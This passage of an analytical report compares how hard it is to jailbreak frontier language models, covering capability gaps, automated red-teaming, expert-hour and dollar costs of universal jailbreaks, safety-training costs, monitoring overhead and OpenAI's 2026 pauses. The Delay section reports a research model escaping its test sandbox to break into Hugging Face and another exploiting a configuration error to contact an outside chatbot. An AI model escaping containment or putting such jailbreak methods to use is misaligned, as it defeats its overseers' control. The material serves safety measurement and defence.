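0.83 would fall to 0.55 if the spread were half as wide, and to 0.23 if it were a quarter as wide. The spread would have to be about a seventh as wide to give 0.097. A narrower spread is probably not the whole explanation, because the 19 models that the organisers later tested with the selected attacks included both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a wide range.

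The attackers differed too. Panfilov's were often less capable than their targets, so they were on the steep part of the curve, where capability matters most. The competition's attackers were a large crowd of people who saw at once whether an attempt had worked and could refine it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most agents broke their rules in nearly every type of task within 10 to 100 attempts with the selected attacks. Attackers this strong are near the top of the curve, where a somewhat more capable target gains little.

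The results also differ partly because the studies measure success differently. Panfilov reports the highest ASR that any attacker achieved against a target, with up to 25 attempts that could adapt to that target. The competition reports the average success of a fixed list of attacks, many of them developed against other models. Such a list works best on models that share weaknesses with the ones the attacks were developed against. The competition found that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, so its success rates vary partly for reasons unrelated to capability.

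Panfilov's R² excludes models with unusually strong safety training for their capability, while the comparison based on the competition did not exclude them. The results suggest that a large lead in capability protects a target from weak attackers, but that the developer's safety work matters more among leading models facing skilled attackers.

### AI red-teamers against human experts

The best AI attackers of 2026 outperform people in at least some tests. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI compared it with human red-teamers on a replica of Dziemian's competition, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and the humans in 13 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or hours each side had, so GPT-Red may not be more skilled per attempt.

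GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5, an ordinary model that OpenAI had only instructed to attack, on ten data-theft scenarios that neither model had trained on. This is further evidence that attack training makes a model a better attacker than general capability alone would.

Meanwhile, human attacks are becoming less effective against the best-defended models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the human competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This fits Panfilov's forecast, but developers' training against those attacks could explain it equally well. People who are free to invent new attacks might do better.

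Automated attacks can find weaknesses in leading models without expert supervision. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that automated attacks with no human expert involved produced at least 620 confirmed harmful answers from each of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### How a deployed model's defences age

A model's trained-in defences stay fixed after release unless the developer updates it, while the attackers' models keep improving. On the Llama 3.3 70B curve, an attacker that scores 60 percent succeeds on 43 percent of requests against a target that scores 80 percent. Once attackers have a model that also scores 80 percent, they succeed on 77 percent. To get back to 43 percent, the developer would have to cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 4.5.

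Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this effect directly. They had groups of 16 AI agents search for hidden instructions that would make a target take an action its user hadn't asked for. The table shows how often the agents succeeded within 150 attempts in 100 scenarios, with each Gemini model running them.

| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
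| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted about four-fifths of the attacks from models of its own generation or the one before, but less than a third of those from Gemini 4 Argon. For the three Flash targets, replacing the weakest attacker with the strongest multiplied the odds of a successful attack by six to eight. The capability-gap curve predicts a roughly equal factor for different targets. But most of the rise came in the single step to Argon, so general capability may not describe the attackers' progress very well.

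The targets were also improving. When each Gemini model attacked itself, the success rate was 83 percent for 3.6 Flash and 13 percent for 4 Argon. The capability gap is zero in both cases, so it can't explain the drop, and better safety training is a likely reason. Kimi K3, an open model that does well on standard capability tests, was almost defenceless against every attacker.

These percentages don't translate directly into real-world risk. The researchers switched off Google's external defences and chose harmless actions as the attackers' goals, so a model could not use its knowledge of what is dangerous to defend itself. Allowing up to 320 attempts also raised Argon's success rate against itself from 13 to 34 percent.

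Attackers can get better at breaking a deployed model by remembering what worked, even without a new model of their own. In most of the tests, the agents started with a fixed collection of strategies. When Argon started with none but could add each new success to the collection, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 66 to 95 percent.

A developer can respond by training against the strongest attacker it has. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. One class of attack that had succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 now succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Training GPT-Red took as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Some of these results also come from tests with the same attacker used in training, and a different or stronger attacker might succeed more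 often.

The safety effort a model needs thus depends on when attackers use it, as well as on its own capability. If the attackers' best models improve as fast as the target models, the capability gap stays the same, and the same kind of safety training could keep the attack success rate steady across generations. But an older model that remains in service falls further behind the attackers' models every year. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

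Retesting helps only if the developer can still change the system. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it, add a monitor or withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can't patch copies of an open model that other people already have, so the safeguards it is released with would have to withstand future attackers too.

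## How much does it cost to break a deployed frontier model?

Commercial models have defences that most experiments leave out, such as monitoring software and staff who fix reported weaknesses. Two organisations have measured how hard it is to get past a complete system's defences. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates the cost in dollars.

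### Hours of expert work

By late 2025 the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so it is more useful to compare how long each one took. In its best-known comparison, on biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model because a publicly known attack still worked. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

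If this were a steady trend, the time needed would double about every five weeks. But the Institute doesn't name the models or say whether the same developer made both, and it found differences nearly as large among recent models. The table combines the Institute's report with the figures Davies gave in the 2025 talk.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
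| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Developer, recent models (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Two developers' recent models can differ tenfold, so much of the 40-fold difference between the two models could be due to who made them rather than when they were released. The second row helps explain why public reports conflict. A developer can truthfully report that its model resisted experts for hours, while people on social media get the same model to produce other harmful text within minutes.

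Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed systems, according to a summary published with Davies's talk. Whoever runs such a model controls its safeguards and can switch off any monitoring software.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One reason it is rough is that the ten minutes is the time it takes to apply a known attack, while the seven hours is the time it takes to invent one. Once somebody publishes the new attack, the next person may also need only minutes, until the developer fixes the weakness. Davies also says the team has responded to each improvement in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so a model that takes as long to break as its predecessor may be better defended.

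We also have to convert expert hours into the time a likely attacker would need. In the earlier example based on Clymer and colleagues' method, the safeguards cancelled out the model's help only if a novice needed ten weeks to evade them. Ten working weeks are about 400 hours, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to evade would be enough only if the novice were about 57 times slower. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts but gives no figure.

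### Tests of OpenAI's models in 2026

When the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks with many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration error kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

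The next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before the launch, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

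These results don't show expert time continuing to climb after the seven hours of 2025, but that doesn't mean progress stopped, because cyber requests may have started with much weaker protection than biological ones. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6 percent of the cyber cases.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0 percent, which fell to 0 percent after OpenAI strengthened them against this attack. The jailbreak therefore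 got past the model's own refusals, but the surrounding software stopped most of the damage. The Institute still found other jailbreaks within hours, so even a very large automated search can miss weaknesses that skilled people find quickly.

Automated search, such as the method UK AISI introduced in February 2026, now replaces some of the hours experts would spend on an attack, so human time is becoming a less complete measure of an attack's cost.

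OpenAI has published refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, but its summaries don't include expert hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold. OpenAI also strengthened its protections because Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, so the improvement can't be credited to capability alone.

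### A price for each universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares developers under more uniform conditions. In June and July 2026, its researchers ran the same collection of attacks against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and three older models. They built the attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,500 combinations, of which a program chose 1,000 at random and one experienced red-teamer designed 500.

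The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details that have little use except to cause harm, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of them moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain.

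| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on querying the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Total spending therefore works out to about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

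Expert-guided combinations were far more likely than random ones to be universal in at least one domain. The share rose from 6.3 to 77 percent for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8 to 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success rates under the two approaches had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, so experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

Testing without attacks would have made all four models look fairly safe and hidden most of the differences between them. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

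The 75 percent threshold is also stricter than it looks. When FAR.AI compared its automated judges with human reviewers, the judges missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures. If those rates applied to every attack, a measured success rate of 75 percent would require a true rate α for which

0.764 · α + 0.023 · (1 − α) = 0.75,

which gives α = 98 percent. In biology the judges missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 percent on average and fail the test. The miss rate evidently varies between attacks, since ten combinations did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks, most of all in biology. This doesn't explain the zeros for the Claude and GPT models. When people read 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they confirmed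 no successful attack that the judges had missed.

### How finding nothing gives a lower bound

A model with no known jailbreak has no average cost, because the total would have to be divided by zero. FAR.AI instead uses a second cost estimate, which imagines an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

c · q · (n / w) · d,

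where c is the price of one query, q is the average number of queries spent on each combination, n is the number of combinations tested, and w is the number of those that would be expected to pass as universal. The last factor, d, raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because they then represent fewer separate weaknesses.

The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Each remaining combination gets 95 more queries, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and one that works 75 percent of the time. If one combination in ten passes the first step, q is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5. At an illustrative ten cents per query, with one universal jailbreak in every 50 combinations and no near-copies, finding one would cost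 about $88.

When no combination works, w is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. A limited test can't support that conclusion, because jailbreaks may exist but be rare. FAR.AI therefore uses the same reasoning as in the tests of repeated attempts. If more than about 0.3 percent of random combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be below 5 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, an attacker would have to try at least 334 combinations on average to find one that works. FAR.AI applies this "rule of three" by setting w to 3 in the formula.

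The step from 334 combinations to $14,200 is harder to follow. It works out to about $43 per combination, or more than $5 per query if nearly every combination fails the eight-request screen. FAR.AI also gives the same bound for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, and for an attacker who skips the screen and sends 103 queries every time. These bounds should differ, because the formula depends on each model's prices and the number of queries. The $14,200 is best read as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

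The bound also depends on how much FAR.AI tested. Two models with no known universal jailbreak get the same figure after the same amount of testing, even if one is far more robust than the other. If the tests cost T dollars in total and every attack fails, the bound is T/3. To show by this method that a jailbreak costs more than $1 million, a developer would have to spend about $3 million on attacks that all fail. If safety required the cost of attack to rise tenfold with each generation, the cost of this kind of testing would also rise tenfold, however efficient the defences became.

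### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested two versions of Grok, which allows a comparison between models from the same developer. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them overall.

Screening software may explain the difference between domains, although FAR.AI doesn't report whether the software changed between the two versions. The table shows how often the developer's system rejected requests before they reached the model, and the estimated cost to an attacker who stops at the first success. The rejection rates are averages across the two kinds of request, sent without a jailbreak.

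| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked first | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked first | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Chemistry | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

For both models, biology was the only domain with heavy screening and the only one without a universal jailbreak. General capability is the same in every row, so it can't explain why biology was at least 24 times as expensive to attack as any other domain. Partial screening seems to have achieved little, since Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in chemistry, where the system blocked 39 percent of requests. Defences other than screening before the answer can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only about 1 percent of chemistry requests at that stage,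 but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer also checks answers as the model writes them.

The ranking of domains depends on how cost is measured. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks cost only $24, making cyber the model's weakest domain. The table's figures allow for near-copies and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works, and by those figures cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found one. The ranking of models is more stable, with Grok 4.5 cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under every setting FAR.AI tried. For example, skipping the eight-request screen raises the typical cost from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

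### What the prices leave out

The leaderboard excludes adaptive attacks, which use the target's response to each attempt to improve the next, because running them on every model and request would have cost too much. This omission matters most for the models with no known universal jailbreaks, since FAR.AI expects adaptive attacks to be especially effective where fixed ones stop working.

Earlier research shows that tests without adaptive attacks can be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. These were research defences rather than complete commercial systems, but a low success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness for both.

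OpenAI's models provide a more direct check. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK AI Security Institute found them for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours. The New York Times reports that the Institute pays staff below senior level up to about $195,000 a year. At that salary, and assuming 1,800 working hours a year, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 cost about $650 in wages, far below FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the Institute's test, and the wages leave out computing costs and the staff's years of practice. But FAR.AI's bound covers only one search method, and a skilled attacker may have a cheaper one.

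Claude Fable 5 had also been repaired shortly before its test. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing it. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Such repairs limit how long a jailbreak stays useful. If an attacker needs access for six months and the developer closes each jailbreak after a week, the attacker has to run a six-hour search about 26 times, which takes about 156 hours in total. The time needed to find the first jailbreak then matters less than how fast the developer finds and fixes it.

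Other omissions make attacks look cheaper than they are. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they cover queries but not the work of building it. They also leave out the cost of suspended accounts. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone cause harm. It says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

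The leaderboard's July edition also predates GPT-6 Astra. FAR.AI plans to add new models and make the test harder as attacks improve, but prices from a later edition with stronger attacks wouldn't be comparable with the July ones unless FAR.AI also retested the older models.

Even with these limits, a more than fiftyfold gap between leading models of the same period is too large to be explained by measurement error. The gap is also consistent with the weak correlation between capability and robustness in the public competition (R² = 0.097). Like the Institute, FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to investment, citing more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

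An attacker can choose among models, so what matters to society is often the lowest cost of breaking one that can help with the attack. If all four models could help, the attacker could break the $58 model, and further spending on safeguards by the developers of the other three would change little. If only the most capable model could help, the attacker would have to pay to break that one until other models matched its capability. The UK AI Security Institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available. Its length depends on how quickly less protected models become as capable, which the leading developer can't control by spending more on its own safeguards.

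## What do developers spend on safety for each model generation?

No leading developer appears to publish how much compute it uses for safety training in each generation of models. Panfilov and colleagues would have needed that figure to measure how well their targets were defended. Without it, outsiders can't plot the compute developers use for safety against capability, let alone the compute a model needs. They are closer to having a public record of capability, since *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decided to publish how its perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, have changed over time. For safety effort, they have only scattered figures from different companies and years.

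### InstructGPT in 2022

The clearest compute figures come from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune the model. The contractors also ranked alternative answers, which OpenAI used to train a reward model (or preference model) for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

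| Training stage, largest model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.65% |
| Both later stages | 64.9 | 1.8% |

A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Even for this well-documented model, an outside estimate was only an eighth of OpenAI's figure. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the stage that used the rankings at about 0.2 percent of pretraining compute. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's total includes the extra pretraining updates that OpenAI mixed in to keep the model from losing skills.

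The same training also taught the model to be helpful, so the 1.8 percent doesn't measure spending on safety alone. The training was also a commercial success, since contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI would have had good reason to pay for it even if it had no concern about safety.

InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and Ouyang and colleagues write that it usually followed instructions even if that could lead to harm. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible.

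Still, 1.8 percent is a useful upper limit on the compute spent making this model safer after pretraining, excluding experimental runs. Even a small amount of compute can have a large effect, since Howe and colleagues made classifiers far more robust with 0.001 percent of pretraining compute.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, mostly to improve reasoning, coding and other skills with checkable answers. In *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek reported that training its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip hours, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to train its base model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. These companies count compute differently, so the figures don't form a trend line, but accounting differences can't explain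 a gap as large as the one between 2 percent and 100 percent.

This growth has made the upper limit on safety's share of a model's training compute almost useless. If half of that compute goes into reinforcement learning, safety's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 50 percent.

That half is hard to divide because one training run now serves both purposes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company applies its alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It also says the company is improving reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across many tasks, and training models not to exploit weaknesses in their graders. If a model loses points for tampering with the tests in a programming exercise, the same computation trains it to program and to be trustworthy, so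 an accountant could reasonably assign the cost to either purpose.

A stricter method would count only the compute that safety rewards add to an otherwise identical run. But subtracting points for bad behaviour takes hardly any computation, so this method could give a figure near zero even when the training changes the model a great deal. The safety rewards might instead lower performance on the original task, which a count of compute would miss.

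### Capability lost to safety training

Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training),

where Φ is a score on a set of general tests. A negative tax means that the model improved.

We can convert the tax into compute if we know how the score grows with scale. If safety training lowers the score by two points and a tenfold increase in training compute raises it by ten, the developer needs 10^(2/10) = 1.58 times as much compute to recover the loss. For a model that costs a billion dollars to train, recovering two points this way would cost far more than the safety training itself.

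InstructGPT lost some ability in reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these losses by using more compute for the extra pretraining updates. With those updates, the model overtook GPT-3 on one test of sentence completion but remained behind in translation and on two reading tests.

Early evidence suggested that the tax falls as models grow. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models got worse on many tests after this training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better. If that held for safety training in general, larger models would lose less capability to it. But this training, like InstructGPT's, also taught helpfulness, which may explain the improvement.

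Results for reasoning models are less encouraging. *Safety Tax* (2025) followed models through two stages of training. The first taught them to reason and made them less safe, much as later training stages weakened Tulu 3's resistance to jailbreaks. The second, safety training, restored the lost safety but lowered accuracy on reasoning tests. The paper compared two sets of safety examples, and the one that restored more safety, DirectRefusal, also lowered reasoning accuracy more.

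*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces this trade-off to image classifiers, which became less accurate on ordinary pictures after adversarial training. The survey's definition of the tax as an inevitable loss is too strong, given the results for Anthropic's larger models in 2022 and Howe's finding that accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved. *Safety Tax* limits its conclusion to safety training that follows reasoning training.

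Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce the tax by changing that procedure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* restricts the direction in which safety training may change the model's parameters. In the simplest version of this idea, g is the direction in which the model's general error rises fastest and v is the change that safety training would make. The trainer applies

u = v − ((v · g) / (g · g)) · g

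instead of v. Since u · g = 0, a small step in direction u leaves the general error almost unchanged. Larger steps can still do damage, because the calculation is accurate only close to the starting point.

*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that first teaches a reasoning model to think about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with several automatically checkable rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves some of the safety work into pretraining by adding synthetic texts to the data, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

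The tax therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a developer that finds a better method can make a more capable model safe with a smaller tax than its predecessor's. No published measurement compares the tax across successive commercial models. Developers would have to publish scores from before and after safety training. When safety and capability training are mixed together, no model from before safety training exists to test.

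### Classifiers that became cheaper

Running costs are easier to isolate because the safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the constitution.

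*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to answer users. The work also drew on thousands of hours of red-teaming. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then compared this design with three successors. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

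| System | Compute, previous generation = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Attackers found ways past Anthropic's original classifiers, which examined requests and answers separately. Anthropic replaced them with an exchange classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which took 50 percent more compute. The next version reduced compute by screening everything with a classifier about a third as large and passing only about 10 percent of traffic to the full-sized one. Newer classifier models and better engineering also helped reduce compute.

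The production version starts with a probe, a simple formula that combines signals the main model already produces while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate classifier, which accounts for nearly all the remaining computation.

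If the previous generation in this comparison used as much compute as the system Anthropic described in 2025, the production version adds about 0.8 percent (0.035 × 23.7) to the compute used to answer users. This estimate is rough because the classifiers guarded different models.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, about a third lower than the 0.073 percent they measured for the previous generation. They compare their result with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but the 0.073 percent figure is more comparable. Developers can also lower the refusal rate by making a classifier less sensitive, but this reduces security.

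The production version also did better in red-teaming, though this evidence is less decisive than the cost figures. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours. At the previous generation's discovery rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail. The two-stage cascade also passed that test, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

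Protection came to need about 29 times less compute and probably became no weaker, while the models became more capable. The probe's share of the compute should fall further as models grow, because a model's compute per token rises roughly with the square of its width (the number of signals in each layer), while the probe's rises only in proportion to the width. The separate classifier could reverse this trend if it has to be larger to classify a more capable model's output.

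### Monitoring the model itself

OpenAI's newer monitoring uses much more compute. The company estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its most capable models during training and testing took roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored, with large differences between tasks. As in Anthropic's design, detectors that use little compute check every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. But OpenAI's monitoring looks for models trying to steal data, cause damage or get around their restrictions, so it has to examine long sequences of actions as well as single answers.

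The amount of activity that OpenAI monitors also rises with capability. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. After finding on 7 August that the next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the overhead stays at 20 percent of the monitored compute, and the monitored share of a company's compute grows from 10 to 50 percent, monitoring would grow from 2 to 10 percent of its total compute.

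OpenAI's monitoring coverage has continued to expand. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses. OpenAI hasn't said whether the 20 percent estimate still applies. Anthropic's experience suggests that the overhead could fall substantially once engineers have time to work on it.

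### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-known commitment on safety spending dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

This was a promise of a fixed amount, although many people understood it as a permanent fifth of the company's resources. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of today's capacity will be 1.25 percent of its capacity in four years. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, that share will be less than 0.1 percent.

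The team apparently didn't receive even that. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI repeatedly rejected the team's requests for more chips and never gave it close to the promised amount of compute. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute.

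OpenAI published no accounts that would confirm or refute the report. Outsiders can test such a pledge only if the company states what counts as safety work, what total the percentage refers to, and how much it has used so far. OpenAI also did safety work outside the team, so the team's budget was only part of its safety effort.

### Delay

Delays are easier to see from outside, and OpenAI had considerable delays in 2026. In July, one of its research models escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

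| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Until each type of run met new security rules |
| Before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Before 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
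| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
| October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give an amount. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

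Some of this was a one-time expense, because later models can also use OpenAI's research systems once it has rebuilt them with stronger isolation. But the September pause came after much of that work. According to 日本時事新聞, a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, staff stopped the run after two and a half hours, and OpenAI then spent 11 days investigating and adding further barriers.

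Other costs will recur. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also describes pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks while it created new tests from the model's failures and rebuilt the safeguards.

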